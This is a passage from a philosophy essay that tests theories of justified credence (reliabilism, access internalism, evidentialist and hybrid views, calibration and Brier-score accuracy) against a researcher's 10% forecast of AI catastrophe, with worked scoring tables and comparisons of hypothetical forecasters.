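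To apply the theory to our researcher, we have to ask how much confidence her evidence supports. Many evidentialists hold that evidence supports a claim if it makes the claim likely enough. But how likely it makes a claim depends on how likely the claim was to begin with. Beddor gives the example of someone who starts out certain that space invaders live among us and that only tin hats can protect us. No evidence consistent with this could lower his confidence, yet it would be absurd to call him justified. Evidentialists therefore need to say which starting points are reasonable. This matters for AI catastrophe because LeCun and Yampolskiy could have the same evidence and each find that it supported his own probability estimate.

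### How the forecaster differs from Norman

Norman has no idea where his belief could have come from, but the researcher knows that she has spent fifteen years reading about AI and talking to the people who build it, and that people often acquire sound judgement this way. So she can partly answer the question BonJour asks about Norman, which is how he could possibly have come by this information. Her experience explains how she could know a lot about AI systems, but her forecast also depends on how governments and companies will behave for the rest of the century.

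Unlike Norman, who has never compared his hunches with the facts, the researcher has made many smaller judgements that events later confirmed or refuted. She may have correctly expected a control technique to fail on larger models, or expected a capability to take five years and seen it arrive in one. Unless she wrote her judgements down at the time, she may remember the successes better than the mistakes.

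Norman also has no evidence against his belief, and here the researcher is worse off. Like Samantha, she has evidence that her conclusion is wrong, because well-informed people give very different numbers. Her past mistakes put her partly in Casper's position. She also has a much weaker version of the evidence Maud gets from her friends, since Hinton says that nobody knows how to make such an estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

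An internalist can therefore consistently condemn Norman and accept the researcher, because she has reasons that he lacks. But she also has reasons for doubt, which BonJour left out of Norman's story, so an externalist who defends Norman can consistently reject her.

### What an internalist can grant her

Even if the researcher cannot give an argument about AI, she may be able to give one about her own track record. She could argue that her considered judgements have mostly been good on questions in her field that have since been settled, and that her 10% comes from the same sort of judgement, so it is probably not far off. An internalist can accept an argument like this because the researcher can go through its steps on reflection without knowing how her judgement works. If Norman had kept a tally of his hunches and checked them against the newspapers, he could have argued in the same way,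 and BonJour would have had no objection.

The argument is only as strong as her record. That record has to consist of judgements she could not explain when she made them, because success with questions she reasoned through would not show that her unexplained judgements are reliable. Something other than her own sense of being right must also have settled the questions. The inference from those questions to this one is also weak, because none of them was about a catastrophe. Someone might predict next year's AI systems very well and still be a poor judge of whether a civilisation will survive them.

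An internalist can also count evidence that the forecaster cannot put into words, such as a similarity she notices in the way successive control techniques have failed. The internalist must then decide whether the forecaster also has to see that this similarity supports a figure of about 10%. Michael Bergmann's 2006 book *Justification without Awareness* poses a dilemma for internalists who require the believer to be aware of what justifies her. If she must see her ground as a reason for her belief, she has to be justified in seeing it that way, which takes a further ground that she must also see as a reason, and so on without end. If she only has to notice the ground, the forecaster could notice the similarity without any idea that it had anything to do with her number. Her 10% would then be as much of an accident from her own point of view as Norman's belief is from his, which is the result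 internalists wanted the requirement to prevent.

Requiring only that the researcher be able to have these further thoughts doesn't help the internalist much, because the thoughts soon become too complicated for anyone. Mentalists can avoid the dilemma by dropping the awareness requirement, but they then need another explanation of what is wrong with Norman's belief. They can't say that he has nothing in mind, because he has a strong hunch that the President is in New York. If a hunch counts as evidence, Norman may be justified after all. If it doesn't, the researcher's feeling that 10% is about right doesn't count either, and she needs something more, such as her record or the similarity between the failed techniques.

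### The dispute over defeaters

Reliabilists can partly accommodate internalists by saying that a believer's own evidence can defeat her justification even if she doesn't need evidence to be justified. Goldman's condition on defeaters does this. BonJour objected that the condition doesn't deny justification to Norman, who has no other reliable process available that would have led him to drop his belief. He also thought that it denied justification to people who had done nothing wrong. His historian Cecil answers a question correctly by careful research. Cecil also owns a crystal ball that usually answers such questions correctly but would have got this one wrong. BonJour thinks that Cecil is justified even though he didn't consult the ball.

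Goldman can answer that his condition does not require anyone to consult a new source. Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, therefore offers a counterexample in which the believer needs no new source. Harry sees a tree and believes there is a tree in front of him. He can predict very accurately what Peter Unger, as a sceptic in 1975, would have advised anyone to believe, and he admires Unger so much that he would suspend judgement if he thought about that advice, but he isn't thinking about Unger. Goldman's condition implies that Harry's belief is unjustified, because he could have used his reliable ability to predict Unger's advice and would then have dropped the belief. But Harry has no good reason to doubt that he sees a tree.

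In Beddor's other main example, Masha tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening, and he believes her. The head of the department then tells him that budget cuts have ended the search. Clarence hates this man so much that no amount of reflection could make him believe anything the man says, so he still believes there will be an opening. His belief is clearly no longer justified. Yet on Goldman's condition he has no defeater, because no process available to him would have changed his mind.

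The forecasting counterpart of Clarence is a researcher with such contempt for LeCun and everyone who agrees with him that reflecting on the disagreement could not change her mind. Under Goldman's condition, the disagreement could defeat a more open-minded colleague's credence but not hers, even though contempt should not protect a forecast from defeat.

Beddor suggests that reliabilists might instead say that a belief is defeated when the believer has good enough reason to give it up. This gives the right answers about Harry and Clarence, but it uses the notion of a good reason, which Goldman wanted his theory to do without. It would also be a real concession to internalists, because whether the researcher is justified would then depend partly on what she has reason to think about herself and her critics. It would not fully satisfy them, since Norman has no reason to give up his belief unless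 lacking a reason for it is itself a good enough reason to do so.

### When the internalist says no

Suppose the researcher reflects and finds only the number and a feeling that it is about right. She has no record of earlier judgements and cannot identify anything that led her to the number. BonJour would treat her 10% as he treats Norman's belief. She also knows that other experienced people feel just as sure of different figures, and she has found nothing to suggest that her feeling is a better guide than theirs.

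The forecaster may be unable to stop feeling that the risk is about 10%. BonJour answers people who say they can't help their beliefs by pointing out that they can still choose not to use them in reasoning or in deciding what to do. For her this would mean not offering the figure when asked for an estimate, and not relying on it when she chooses what to work on. Nagel points out that such caution protects people from many bad hunches but also makes them give up good ones whose reliability they have not yet established, which is a loss for anyone who cares about truth.

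An internalist can reject the forecaster's 10% and still allow her to hold a view about the risk. If she can find reasons for worry, as Hinton can, they may justify her in thinking the risk is too large to ignore, even if they do not justify any particular number.

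## Views that combine reliability with accessible grounds

BonJour complains that Norman the clairvoyant can find no basis for his belief about the President, and that he has no reason to think a belief with such a basis would be true. William Alston thought that some well-known attacks on reliabilism seemed plausible largely because they did not distinguish these two complaints. In *An Internalist Externalism* (1988), he agrees that a believer needs a basis of a kind she could find, but denies that she needs to know it is a good one.

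### Alston's internalist externalism

On Alston's view, a belief is justified if it rests on an adequate ground and nothing else the believer knows or justifiably believes counts strongly enough against it. The ground must be an experience or another justified belief, of a kind that people can generally discover by reflecting on their situation, without research or experiment. It is adequate if a belief with this ground is in fact very likely to be true, at least in the situations people typically find themselves in. The believer need not have any idea that the ground is adequate.

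Alston wanted to deny justification to people such as an investor whose beliefs about the stock market are always right but pop into his head from nowhere. He thinks we require a believer to be able to find the ground of her belief because we challenge one another's beliefs, as the colleague does when he asks the researcher why she says 10%. A believer can answer such a challenge only with something she can find. Alston allows that some justified believers could not answer it, because many people lack the skill to show what justifies their beliefs.

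Alston also keeps the access requirement weak. Carl Ginet had held that a believer must be able to recognise, just by reflecting clearly, everything that justifies her belief. Alston objects that he may recognise John Jones by subtle cues he can't specify, and that he can't specify most of the varied evidence behind his belief that Republicans are unlikely to be tough on big business. So he requires only that the ground be of a kind people can normally find. A particular ground may be too complex for the believer to retrieve, as our researcher's fifteen years of reading may be.

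Alston considers several ways of requiring access to a ground's adequacy and rejects them all. Requiring a believer to be justified in thinking her ground adequate leads to the regress that Bergmann describes. Requiring only that she be able to work out that it is adequate would leave most adults with few justified beliefs taken from experts. We may be good at recognising the marks of competence, but few of us could produce evidence that people with those marks are usually right.

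### Comesaña's evidentialist reliabilism

Juan Comesaña reached a similar view by adding evidence to reliabilism. In *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?* (2009), he holds that a belief is prima facie justified, meaning justified unless something defeats it, if and only if the believer has some evidence and bases the belief on it, and believing that claim on that evidence is a reliable type of process. Evidence consists of mental states such as experiences and beliefs, and any beliefs it includes must themselves be justified. The type of process is reliable if the claim's objective probability, given the evidence, is above some threshold. In *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?* (2018), he added that the believer must have no larger body of evidence that would bring the probability below the threshold.

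Comesaña brought in evidence partly to solve the generality problem. Any belief-forming process belongs to many types, and the problem is to say which type's reliability counts. The appeal to evidence also seemed to deal with Norman, whose belief pops into his head and so rests on no evidence.

Beddor replies with a version of the story in which Norman's hunches come with a ringing in his ears that only a reliable clairvoyant would ever hear. This experience makes his belief very likely to be true. He meets Comesaña's conditions and seems to meet Alston's too, but he has no more idea than before why he should trust the hunch.

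By 2018 Comesaña had come to accept this kind of objection, and he illustrates it with credences. Weng Hong Tang and others had extended his approach by requiring a credence to match the objective probability of the claim given the believer's ground. Suppose 30% of leaves with a certain shape come from oaks. You know nothing about oaks, but you see a leaf with that shape, and the shape leads you to put 30% on its being an oak leaf. Your credence is exactly right and based on the right feature, yet Comesaña thinks it is plainly unjustified, because you were lucky. Requiring you to appreciate the connection between shape and tree raises the question of what justifies that appreciation, which brings back the regress that Alston wanted to avoid.

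Comesaña concludes that the probability that matters can't depend on regularities in the world that a person would first have to learn about. He replaces such probabilities with evidential probability, the confidence that is rational given certain evidence, which is the same in any world. This removes the counterexamples, since a person whose evidence makes a claim evidentially probable is by definition justified in being confident of it. But he accepts that it gives up reliabilism's ambition to explain justification in other terms. That is a considerable loss for our purposes, because to decide whether the researcher is justified in her 10%, we would have to decide whether 10% is the rational credence on her evidence, which is the question evidentialists had already left us with.

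### Sosa's two grades of knowledge

Ernest Sosa distinguishes two grades of knowledge. A person has animal knowledge if her belief is true because of her competence, much as an archer's arrow may hit the target because of his skill. She has reflective knowledge if she also competently grasps how she came to be right and so can defend the belief against doubts. Sosa can therefore agree with reliabilists that dogs and toddlers know things, and with BonJour that Norman lacks something a careful scientist has. In a later book he describes a person at an eye test who keeps naming letters after they become too small for her to feel sure of them. She thinks she is guessing, but she is always right. Sosa counts this as animal knowledge of a sort, but not as reflective knowledge.

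Hilary Kornblith, a reliabilist, objects that reflection is just another way of forming beliefs, and often a poor one. People who examine their own reasons tend to find flattering ones, so a forecaster who reflects on her number may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Sosa can answer that only competent reflection counts, but then the higher grade seems better only because it involves more reliability. His grades also don't apply directly to our researcher, because knowledge requires a true belief and she has only a credence. We can still ask whether her number comes from a competence, and whether she has a competent view of that competence.

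### Beddor's two hybrids

Beddor wants to give evidence a larger role without abandoning the ambition that Comesaña gave up. His book describes two ways to do this.

He calls one of them Reasons Reliabilism. A person has a prima facie reason to believe something if she is in a state, other than a belief, and a reliable process available to her tends to produce the belief from that state. Seeing the sun go down, for example, gives her a reason to believe that it is setting. If she has a reason to believe one thing, and a conditionally reliable process available to her tends to lead from that belief to another, she also has a reason to believe the second. Her reason to believe that the sun is setting can in this way give her a reason to believe that night will soon fall. She has no reasons of any other kind. Her belief is justified if it rests on such reasons and they are ultimately undefeated.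 A defeater is itself a reason, either to think the belief false or to think that her reasons do not indicate that it is true.

Beddor designed this theory to handle defeat better than Goldman did. In one example, Dina sees a sculpture that looks red, and a museum employee tells her that it is white and lit by hidden red lights. The curator then tells her that the employee is thinking of a different exhibit. The curator's statement defeats the defeater, so Dina's original reason is good again. Goldman's condition wrongly implies that her belief is still defeated, since she could still use the generally reliable process of believing the employee.

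The theory also suggests what is wrong with Norman's belief. He would expect to have seen signs of clairvoyance by now if he had it, and he has seen none, so he has a reason to distrust his hunch. A clairvoyant baby would have no such reason, and Beddor is inclined to think that the baby's clairvoyant beliefs would be justified. Beddor has also softened his view of Clarence, who hates the head of department too much to believe him. If Clarence can't believe him, Clarence's own belief may not be defeated, because nobody is required to do what he can't. If Clarence has the ability and hatred only keeps him from using it, he does have a defeater. The same distinction would apply to a forecaster who can't bring himself to listen to LeCun.

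Internalists can object that a reason of this kind need not be accessible, since Beddor allows that the state behind Norman's hunch might not feel like anything. The theory also does not yet include an account of what justifies a credence, an objection in which Beddor sees some merit.

His other theory, Credal Reliabilism, applies directly to credences. A process is reliable if it tends to produce credences close to the truth. A credence that a person has before taking any evidence into account is justified if it comes from a reliable process that does not use other credences. A later credence is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it from earlier justified credences, and no other credences are justified.

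Beddor links reliability to evidence using a mathematical result by R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew about conditionalising, which means revising one's credences by the rules of probability to take account of everything one has learned. They showed that for any plan that does not conditionalise, there is one that does and is certain to be more accurate. People who ignore evidence are therefore less reliable than they could be. The proof adds together the accuracy of a person's earlier and later credences, and Beddor admits that a reliabilist might want to count only the later ones. No one can conditionalise perfectly, so he suggests that a forecaster might only have to use the most reliable process available to her.

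The starting credence is the harder problem for a forecast of AI catastrophe. The man who was always certain about space invaders is unjustified because no reliable process gave him that certainty. But it is hard to say what reliable process could give anyone a starting credence in AI catastrophe. Someone who starts from a bad one can respond well to the evidence for years and still end up with an unjustified credence of 10%.

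### Three forecasters

To compare these views, imagine three people who all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Carla can name her cues, such as control techniques that failed on larger models and companies that cut short their safety tests, but she can't say how these add up to 10%. Alma has only a feeling of alarm when she thinks about AI, and 10% seems to her to express how strong it is. Flora worked out her figure from arguments she has since forgotten, and she remembers only the figure and that she took care over it.

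Suppose that all three numbers come from sources that are in fact good, in whatever sense is right for a probability, and that none of the numbers has a defeater. The entries show whether each credence is justified or, for Sosa, which grade it would reach.

| View | Carla (names her cues) | Alma (has only alarm) | Flora (forgot her arguments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure reliabilism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
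| Access internalism: she must have access to her ground | Yes | Only if alarm is a reason | Yes, if her memory is a reason |
| Access internalism: she must also see that the ground is good | No | No | Perhaps |
| Internalist externalism (Alston) | Yes | Yes, if she goes by her alarm | Yes when she formed it; left open now |
| Evidentialist reliabilism, 2009 | Yes | Yes, if she goes by her alarm | Yes, if her memory is evidence |
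| Evidentialist reliabilism, 2018 | If her cues make 10% rational | Probably not | If her memory makes 10% rational |
| Animal and reflective grades (Sosa) | Animal, and partly reflective | Animal | Animal, perhaps reflective |
| Reasons Reliabilism | Yes, if extended to credences | Yes, if extended to credences | Yes, if extended to credences |
| Credal Reliabilism | If her starting credence was justified | If her starting credence was justified | If her starting credence was justified |

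Alston accepts Alma, even though he wanted to exclude beliefs that come from nowhere, because her alarm is an experience that she can find as soon as she looks. If the alarm is a good sign of the risk and she bases her number on it, she meets his conditions, as Norman does when he has the ringing in his ears. Comesaña, on his later view, would probably reject her. He argues that an experience is not in itself evidence about unrelated things, just as the words "There is life on Mars" written in the sand are not in themselves evidence of life on Mars. The words would become evidence if we learned that a well-informed person had written them. Similarly, Alma would need some reason to think that her alarm tends to occur when there is danger.

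On the stricter kind of access internalism, Flora may do better than Carla. Carla can identify her cues but can't see why they support 10% rather than 3%. Flora can see why it is sensible to trust a figure she once worked out carefully, even though she can't recall her arguments, especially if her careful work has usually turned out well. Alston's 1988 paper doesn't settle whether Flora is justified now, because it deals only with justification when a belief is formed.

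On Credal Reliabilism, forgetting the arguments is not in itself a problem for Flora, because she can revise her earlier credence without remembering them. But if she reads about a failed control technique, she may not know whether that failure was among her original reasons. If it was, raising her credence would count it twice.

Defeaters would change some of these verdicts, but the defeater Beddor finds for Norman does not apply as easily to Alma. Norman could have checked his hunches about the President and should have noticed that nothing ever confirmed them. Alma's alarm is about a catastrophe that has not happened, so nothing could yet have confirmed it, and the lack of confirmation gives her little reason to doubt it. Disagreement is a bigger problem for her. If other people are just as alarmed but say 2% or 40%, she has reason to doubt that she can get the right figure from her alarm.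 Carla can at least ask whether those who disagree with her know about the failed techniques.

### Which of the three is she?

Most of the combined views can accept Carla's forecast, as can pure reliabilists and the more lenient internalists, but they disagree about Alma's. Two philosophers with different theories may therefore agree about a real forecaster if both think she is like Carla, while two reliabilists who share a theory may disagree because one suspects that her number comes from a source less reliable than she believes.

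Hinton looks like Carla, since he can list what worries him but not derive a figure from it. Yet listing cues does not show that they produced the number. Alston counts as a person's grounds only those features that actually influenced the belief. He compares two people who see the same dog and believe it is a collie. One recognises features that only collies have, while the other would call any largish dog a collie, so they have different grounds. Similarly, a forecaster may talk about failed control techniques when she would have given 10% for any technology described to her in frightening terms. She would then be like Alma, although she sounded like Carla. One test would be to show her good evidence that some of the techniques had worked after all and see whether she changed her number.

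Our researcher could be like any of the three. If she can recall the similarity between the failed techniques, she is like Carla. If she finds only the number and a feeling that it is about right, she seems to be like Alma, but she may once have had good arguments that she no longer remembers having. She can't find out by reflection whether she did, so it matters to a reliabilist but not to an access internalist.

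## What reliability means for a probability

Because a credence of 0.1 is neither true nor false, Goldman's test of whether a process produces mostly true beliefs does not apply to the researcher's forecast. We could ask instead how often the events she gives credence to happen, but this test is too strict on low credences. If she gives 10% to each of a hundred events, about ninety of them should not happen. Tang's *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* shows that the test can also be too lenient. Suppose we know it rains in our city on 90% of days, but we put the chance of rain at 51% every day next month, and it then rains every day. Every event we gave credence to happened, even though 51% was far too low.

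Some reliabilists ask instead whether a process's credences match how often things happen, and others ask how close the credences come to the truth.

### Calibration over similar situations

Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, measures reliability by calibration. A process is perfectly calibrated if one in ten of the claims to which it gives 10% is true, nine in ten of those to which it gives 90%, and so on. To measure how far a process falls short of this, Dunn groups together the claims that received the same credence and calculates

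calibration error = Σ (nⱼ / N) × (rⱼ − bⱼ)²

Here bⱼ is the credence given to the claims in group j, rⱼ is the share of those claims that are true, nⱼ is their number, and N is the total number of claims. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 80 claims, of which 8 are true, and 50% to 20 claims, of which 14 are true. The 80 claims add nothing to her error, and the 20 add 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.008.

Dunn judges a process by the credences it would produce in nearby situations as well as those it has actually produced, so that a lucky record doesn't count as reliability. He imagines a professor who lies to the first, third and fifth student who ask him a question each day, and tells the truth to the second, fourth and sixth. Jane has always happened to be an even-numbered visitor, so everything she has learned from him is true, but her method isn't reliable. In the nearby situations, Dunn lets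 accidents vary, such as Jane's place in the queue, and holds regular patterns fixed, such as laws of nature and the professor's habit.

On this account, a forecaster could be calibrated about AI catastrophe without a track record, because her calibration depends partly on what would happen in situations that never arise. For the same reason, nobody can observe her calibration directly. Even where a record exists, it takes many scored questions to show that a process is badly calibrated.

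### Matching a credence to its ground

Tang starts from Alston's idea that a justified belief rests on a ground that makes it likely to be true. He proposes that if a person S has a credence of x in a claim X, the credence is justified only if S bases it on a ground g such that

P(X given S has ground g) ≈ x

P is a hypothetical frequency, the share of cases in which the claim is true among all the cases, real or imagined, in which S forms a similar credence on a similar ground. Comesaña attacked this condition with his example of the oak leaf.

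The condition allows a middling credence in a claim whose truth is already settled. Suppose we know that Jack tells the truth 60% of the time, and we have no other evidence about what he says. Each of his claims is either true or false, but a credence of 0.6 in it is justified because 60% of the claims we accept on this basis are true.

Tang also requires that S have no more inclusive ground with a different frequency. Someone who seems to see an elephant but ignores her memory of taking a drug that makes people hallucinate elephants is not justified in being confident that one is there. Similarly, the researcher could not defend her 10% by citing the evidence she had two years ago if she has since learned something that changes the frequency.

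Pettigrew argues in *What is justified credence?* (2018) that Dunn's calibration requirement and Tang's condition, once we tidy them up, are satisfied by exactly the same credences. He borrows Comesaña's way of identifying the process, so in the researcher's case the process is forming a credence of 0.1 in AI catastrophe on ground g. This process only ever produces a credence of 0.1, and it operates in the cases in which she has g. It is therefore calibrated if a catastrophe happens in about a tenth of the nearby cases in which she has g, which is Tang's condition.

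Pettigrew then asks why anyone should want a credence that matches this frequency. It could match many other quantities, such as the share of people with the same ground who are confident of the claim. Calibration does not seem valuable in itself, because it can be too easy to achieve. Anyone who gives 50% to every claim and to its negation is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one claim in each pair is true. He calls the missing explanation the Connection Problem.

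His solution starts from the idea that we want credences to be accurate, meaning high in truths and low in falsehoods. He proposes that a credence is justified if, given its ground, no other credence in the same claim has a noticeably higher expected accuracy. This leads back to Tang's condition if we measure accuracy with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a person always expects her own credence to score better than any other. Under such a rule, if a claim is true in a fraction p of the cases, a credence of p has the highest average accuracy.

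Some plausible scoring rules are not proper. If we scored forecasts simply by their distance from the truth, someone who thought a catastrophe had a 10% chance would expect a better score for saying 0% than for saying 10%.

Tang says that a credence is better justified the closer it is to the frequency. Zhao (2022), in *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, argues that this does not properly explain how justification comes in degrees. Drawing on Alston, Zhao suggests that a person's own perspective can strengthen the justification of her credence as well as defeat it. Suppose two forecasters say 10% on equally good grounds, and one also has good reason to trust her judgement. On Zhao's amendment, her forecast could be better justified than the other's, although both match the frequency equally well. An internalist would welcome this, but the other forecaster could still be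 justified without such a reason.

### A worked score

Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, builds accuracy into the definition of reliability. One of the rules he uses is based on the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

accuracy = 1 − (T − c)²

T is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and c is the credence. A credence's reliability score is its average accuracy across all situations relevantly similar to the believer's. These might be situations close to the believer's own, or situations in which conditions are normal for forming beliefs, and Beddor does not choose between them. A starting credence is justified only if its reliability score is above some threshold.

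Suppose 5 of 100 relevantly similar situations end in catastrophe. A credence of 0.05 has an accuracy of 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975, in each of those 5 and 1 − 0.05², or 0.9975, in each of the other 95. Its average accuracy is 0.9525.

| Credence in catastrophe | Accuracy in the 5 catastrophes | Accuracy in the other 95 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9500 |
| 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.9975 | 0.9525 |
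| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.9500 |
| 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.9375 | 0.9125 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.7500 |
| 0.9999 | almost 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0502 |

If the event happens in a fraction f of the situations, the average score for credence c is 1 − f(1 − f) − (c − f)². The best possible average is 1 − f(1 − f), which a forecaster gets by giving f itself. Any other credence lowers the average by the square of its distance from f. If the true frequency of catastrophe is 5%, a forecaster who says 10% loses only 0.0025, the same as one who rules out catastrophe altogether.

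This makes it hard to set a threshold. At 0.95, every credence from 0 to 0.10 passes. At 0.90, every credence up to about 0.28 passes, which includes both the median and the mean of the AI Impacts survey. Either threshold would exclude Yampolskiy, but both would pass people who say 1% and people who say 10%, and a government might act very differently on those two figures. If catastrophe happened in 20 of the 100 situations, the best possible score would be 0.84, so with a threshold of 0.90 even a forecaster who said exactly 20% would be unjustified.

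Beddor does not insist on the Brier rule, and another strictly proper rule would separate some of these forecasters. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Someone who gave catastrophe no chance would score minus infinity in each of the 5 catastrophes, making her average infinitely bad. The person who said 10% would do only slightly worse than the person who said 5%. Whether complete confidence that AI is safe can be justified in this example may therefore depend on the choice of rule.

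Beddor thinks it plausible that the threshold varies by topic and equals the highest score the person can achieve on that topic. (He writes that her score must be above the threshold, but on this proposal she can only equal it.) This helps him answer an objection from Dunn. Suppose that 95% of the blue patches one sees in trees are blue jays and 70% of the red patches are cardinals. Someone who sees a red patch and is 70% confident that it is a cardinal scores 0.79 on Beddor's scale. Someone who sees a blue patch and is only 60% confident that it is a blue jay scores 0.83, although his credence is plainly the worse response to what he saw. Dunn concludes that accuracy is the wrong measure of reliability. But if the threshold depends on the topic, the first person meets hers, because 0.79 is the highest possible score for a red patch, while the second falls short of his, because he could have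 scored 0.9525.

On this proposal, a researcher who says 10% when the right figure is 5% is justified if 10% was the best she could do, but unjustified if she could have reached 5%, even though she misses the top score by only 0.0025. Tang's condition is hardly clearer about her case, because he leaves vague how close a credence must be to the frequency to count as approximately equal to it. A tolerance of five percentage points would again accept every credence from 0 to 10%.

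### When every similar situation ends the same way

The discussion so far has assumed that some similar situations end in catastrophe and others do not, but they might all end the same way. If nobody can control AI systems beyond a certain level of power, and competition makes it almost certain that someone will build them, catastrophe might happen in every situation similar to ours. If control is fairly easy, it might happen in none. Dunn's way of choosing situations makes such uniform results more likely, because the difficulty of controlling a given kind of AI system seems more like a law of nature than like Jane's place in the queue. If the outcome depends on a few close political decisions, some similar situations could end in catastrophe and others not.

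Beddor shows that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, the credence with the highest reliability score equals the share of similar situations in which the claim is true. If catastrophe happens in all of them, the best credence is 1, and the researcher's 10% scores 0.19. If it happens in none, the best credence is 0, and her 10% scores 0.99.

She might say that her 10% expresses doubt about which of the two cases is ours. By her own estimate, 10% would then be the best credence, with an expected score of 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.91, compared with 0.90 for a credence of 0. But the reliability score averages over the situations that are in fact similar to hers, which all end the same way, and not over the possibilities she cannot rule out. So if her 10% is justified on Beddor's account, it is because she cannot do better.

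It is hard to say which methods the researcher is able to use. Beddor requires that a method always give the same credences when the person learns the same things. This excludes methods that would require her to know more than her evidence tells her, such as one that gives 1 exactly when catastrophe is coming. It does not exclude always giving 0, which would have a perfect score if catastrophe happens in none of the similar situations. Beddor allows that limits on memory and reasoning can also put a method out of reach. Perhaps the researcher, knowing what she knows, could not make herself certain that AI is safe.

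Tang objects to relying on ability in this way. He describes someone who knows that if p then q, and that q is false, but who can't infer that p is false. She gives that conclusion a low credence because she has no better method, and it would be odd to call the credence perfectly justified. We could say instead that a method is available only if the person's evidence permits its results. This would explain why the researcher can't simply choose 0. But we would then need to know which credences her evidence permits, and knowing that would let us judge the researcher's 10% without scoring it for accuracy.

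Tang has his own way of dealing with events that can happen only once. Ida, for example, has a credence of 0.9 that Charles Darwin was born in 1809, because her biology teacher told her so. It makes little sense to ask how often Darwin is born in 1809, so Tang says we should look at the other things Ida comes to believe with a credence of 0.9 because this teacher told her. If about 90% of them are true, her credence about Darwin's year of birth may be justified.

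The researcher's 10% might be justified in the same way even if no situation similar to ours ends in catastrophe, provided that about a tenth of the other claims to which she gives 10% by the same process are true. Pettigrew's argument that calibration and Tang's condition coincide doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to a process that produces a credence in a single claim. Her 10% is unjustified on that narrow understanding of the process if all similar situations end the same way. Tang understands the process more broadly, so her 10% may be justified on his account, but only if we can say which other claims come from the same process.

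### Calibrated forecasts that tell us little

A forecaster can be calibrated but bad at forecasting catastrophes if her other forecasts are counted too. Suppose she gives 10% to 100 claims about AI. Fifty are about disasters, and none of these comes true. The other fifty are about new products and laws, and ten of these come true. She is perfectly calibrated across the 100 claims, although her forecasts were too high for disasters and too low for products and laws.

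A forecaster can also be calibrated by always giving the base rate, which is how often an event of a certain kind happens in general. If it rains on 20% of days, someone who forecasts a 20% chance of rain every day is calibrated without using any information about the particular day. Dunn compares two ways of diagnosing a broken finger. Of 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 have a fracture. One method gives each of them a 70% chance of a fracture. The other also considers pain. It gives a 90% chance to the 50 patients in severe pain, of whom 45 have a fracture, and a 50% chance to the 50 in mild pain, of whom 25 do. If these frequencies are not due to chance, both methods are perfectly calibrated, but a doctor would prefer the one that considers pain.

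The Brier score reflects this difference. Dunn uses a result from meteorology that splits the inaccuracy of a set of forecasts into calibration error and refinement. Refinement is low when the forecasts separate the cases where the event happens from those where it doesn't. Both methods have a calibration error of 0, but refinement is 0.21 for the method that ignores pain and 0.17 for the other. Dunn regards this ability to separate cases as a virtue distinct from reliability. He adds that a doctor who could use both methods would plausibly be better justified in relying on the one that uses more of the evidence.

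Tang's condition on more inclusive grounds gives the firmer verdict that the forecaster who says 20% every day is unjustified if she is ignoring weather data she has that would change the frequency. Beddor can agree, because he scores starting credences one way and credences that respond to evidence another. Suppose that it rains in half of similar situations and that the view from the window is right about rain 90% of the time. Someone who sees rain should become 90% confident that it is raining, but a fixed credence of 0.9 would score only 0.59 across all the situations, compared with 0.75 for a fixed 0.5. Beddor therefore scores the whole method of looking and adjusting, which gets 0.91. The later credence is justified only if it comes from a sufficiently reliable method of this kind.

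The scores in the table are therefore those of starting credences, or of forecasters who would give the same number in all 100 situations. Suppose a warning sign appears in 20 of the 100, and 4 of the 5 catastrophes happen in those 20. A forecaster who uses the sign says 20% when she sees it and 1.25% when she doesn't. She and the forecaster who always says 5% are both perfectly calibrated. She has identified the fifth of the situations where most of the catastrophes happen, but her average accuracy is 0.958, only about 0.006 better than his, so very useful knowledge about rare events may hardly change the score.

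Our researcher gave about the same figure last year as she does now. This might be because nothing she has seen since then should have changed it, or because she would say 10% whatever happened. In the second case, the figure could still be calibrated, but her fifteen years of experience would not support it.

### Forecasters who give a range

The researcher said "about 10%", and she would reject 1% and 50%. Perhaps she has no exact credence, only a range such as 5% to 20%, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. Scott Sturgeon argues that evidence can require this. If all we know about a box of well-mixed balls is that between 80% and 90% of them are red, he thinks our credence that a ball drawn at random will be red should be that whole range, not any single number within it.

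Tang grants for the sake of argument that a credence can be a range, but argues in *Reliabilism and Imprecise Credences* that this is hard to reconcile with any of the reliabilist accounts. A range can't equal a frequency, because a frequency is a single number. If we ask only that the frequency fall within the range, forecasters do best by being as vague as possible, since a range from 0 to 100% can never be wrong.

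Accuracy scores have a similar problem. One proposal scores a range by whichever end is closer to the truth, which again rewards vagueness. We could add a penalty for width, but Tang shows that no penalty gives the right result. A range from 10% to 90% would have an inaccuracy of 0.01 plus the penalty whether or not the event happened, while an exact 50% always has an inaccuracy of 0.25. The range therefore always scores better if the penalty is less than 0.24, always scores worse if it is more, and scores the same if it is exactly 0.24. But on Sturgeon's view, some evidence calls for the range and other evidence calls for exactly 50%. Miriam Schoenfield has proved more generally that, on any acceptable numerical measure of accuracy, for every range there is an exact credence that is at least as accurate however things turn out. A reliabilist who relies on accuracy therefore can't say that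 the researcher's evidence requires a range.

Tang suggests treating the range as indeterminacy, an idea he takes from Ben Levinstein. On this view, there is no fact about which number from 5% to 20% is the researcher's credence. She does not have a special kind of credence that covers the whole range. Tang proposes that such a state is justified if the frequency with which the claim is true, given her ground, is indeterminate over the same range. This could happen if nothing settled which situations count as similar to ours, and different reasonable choices put the share that end in catastrophe anywhere from 5% to 20%.

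## Which process a forecast belongs to

If reliability is calibration, as Dunn proposes, the researcher's 10% comes from a reliable process only if about a tenth of the claims that process assigns 10% are true. We then have to decide which process that is, and her forecast may be justified under one choice but not another. This is the generality problem, which Comesaña hoped to solve by bringing in evidence.

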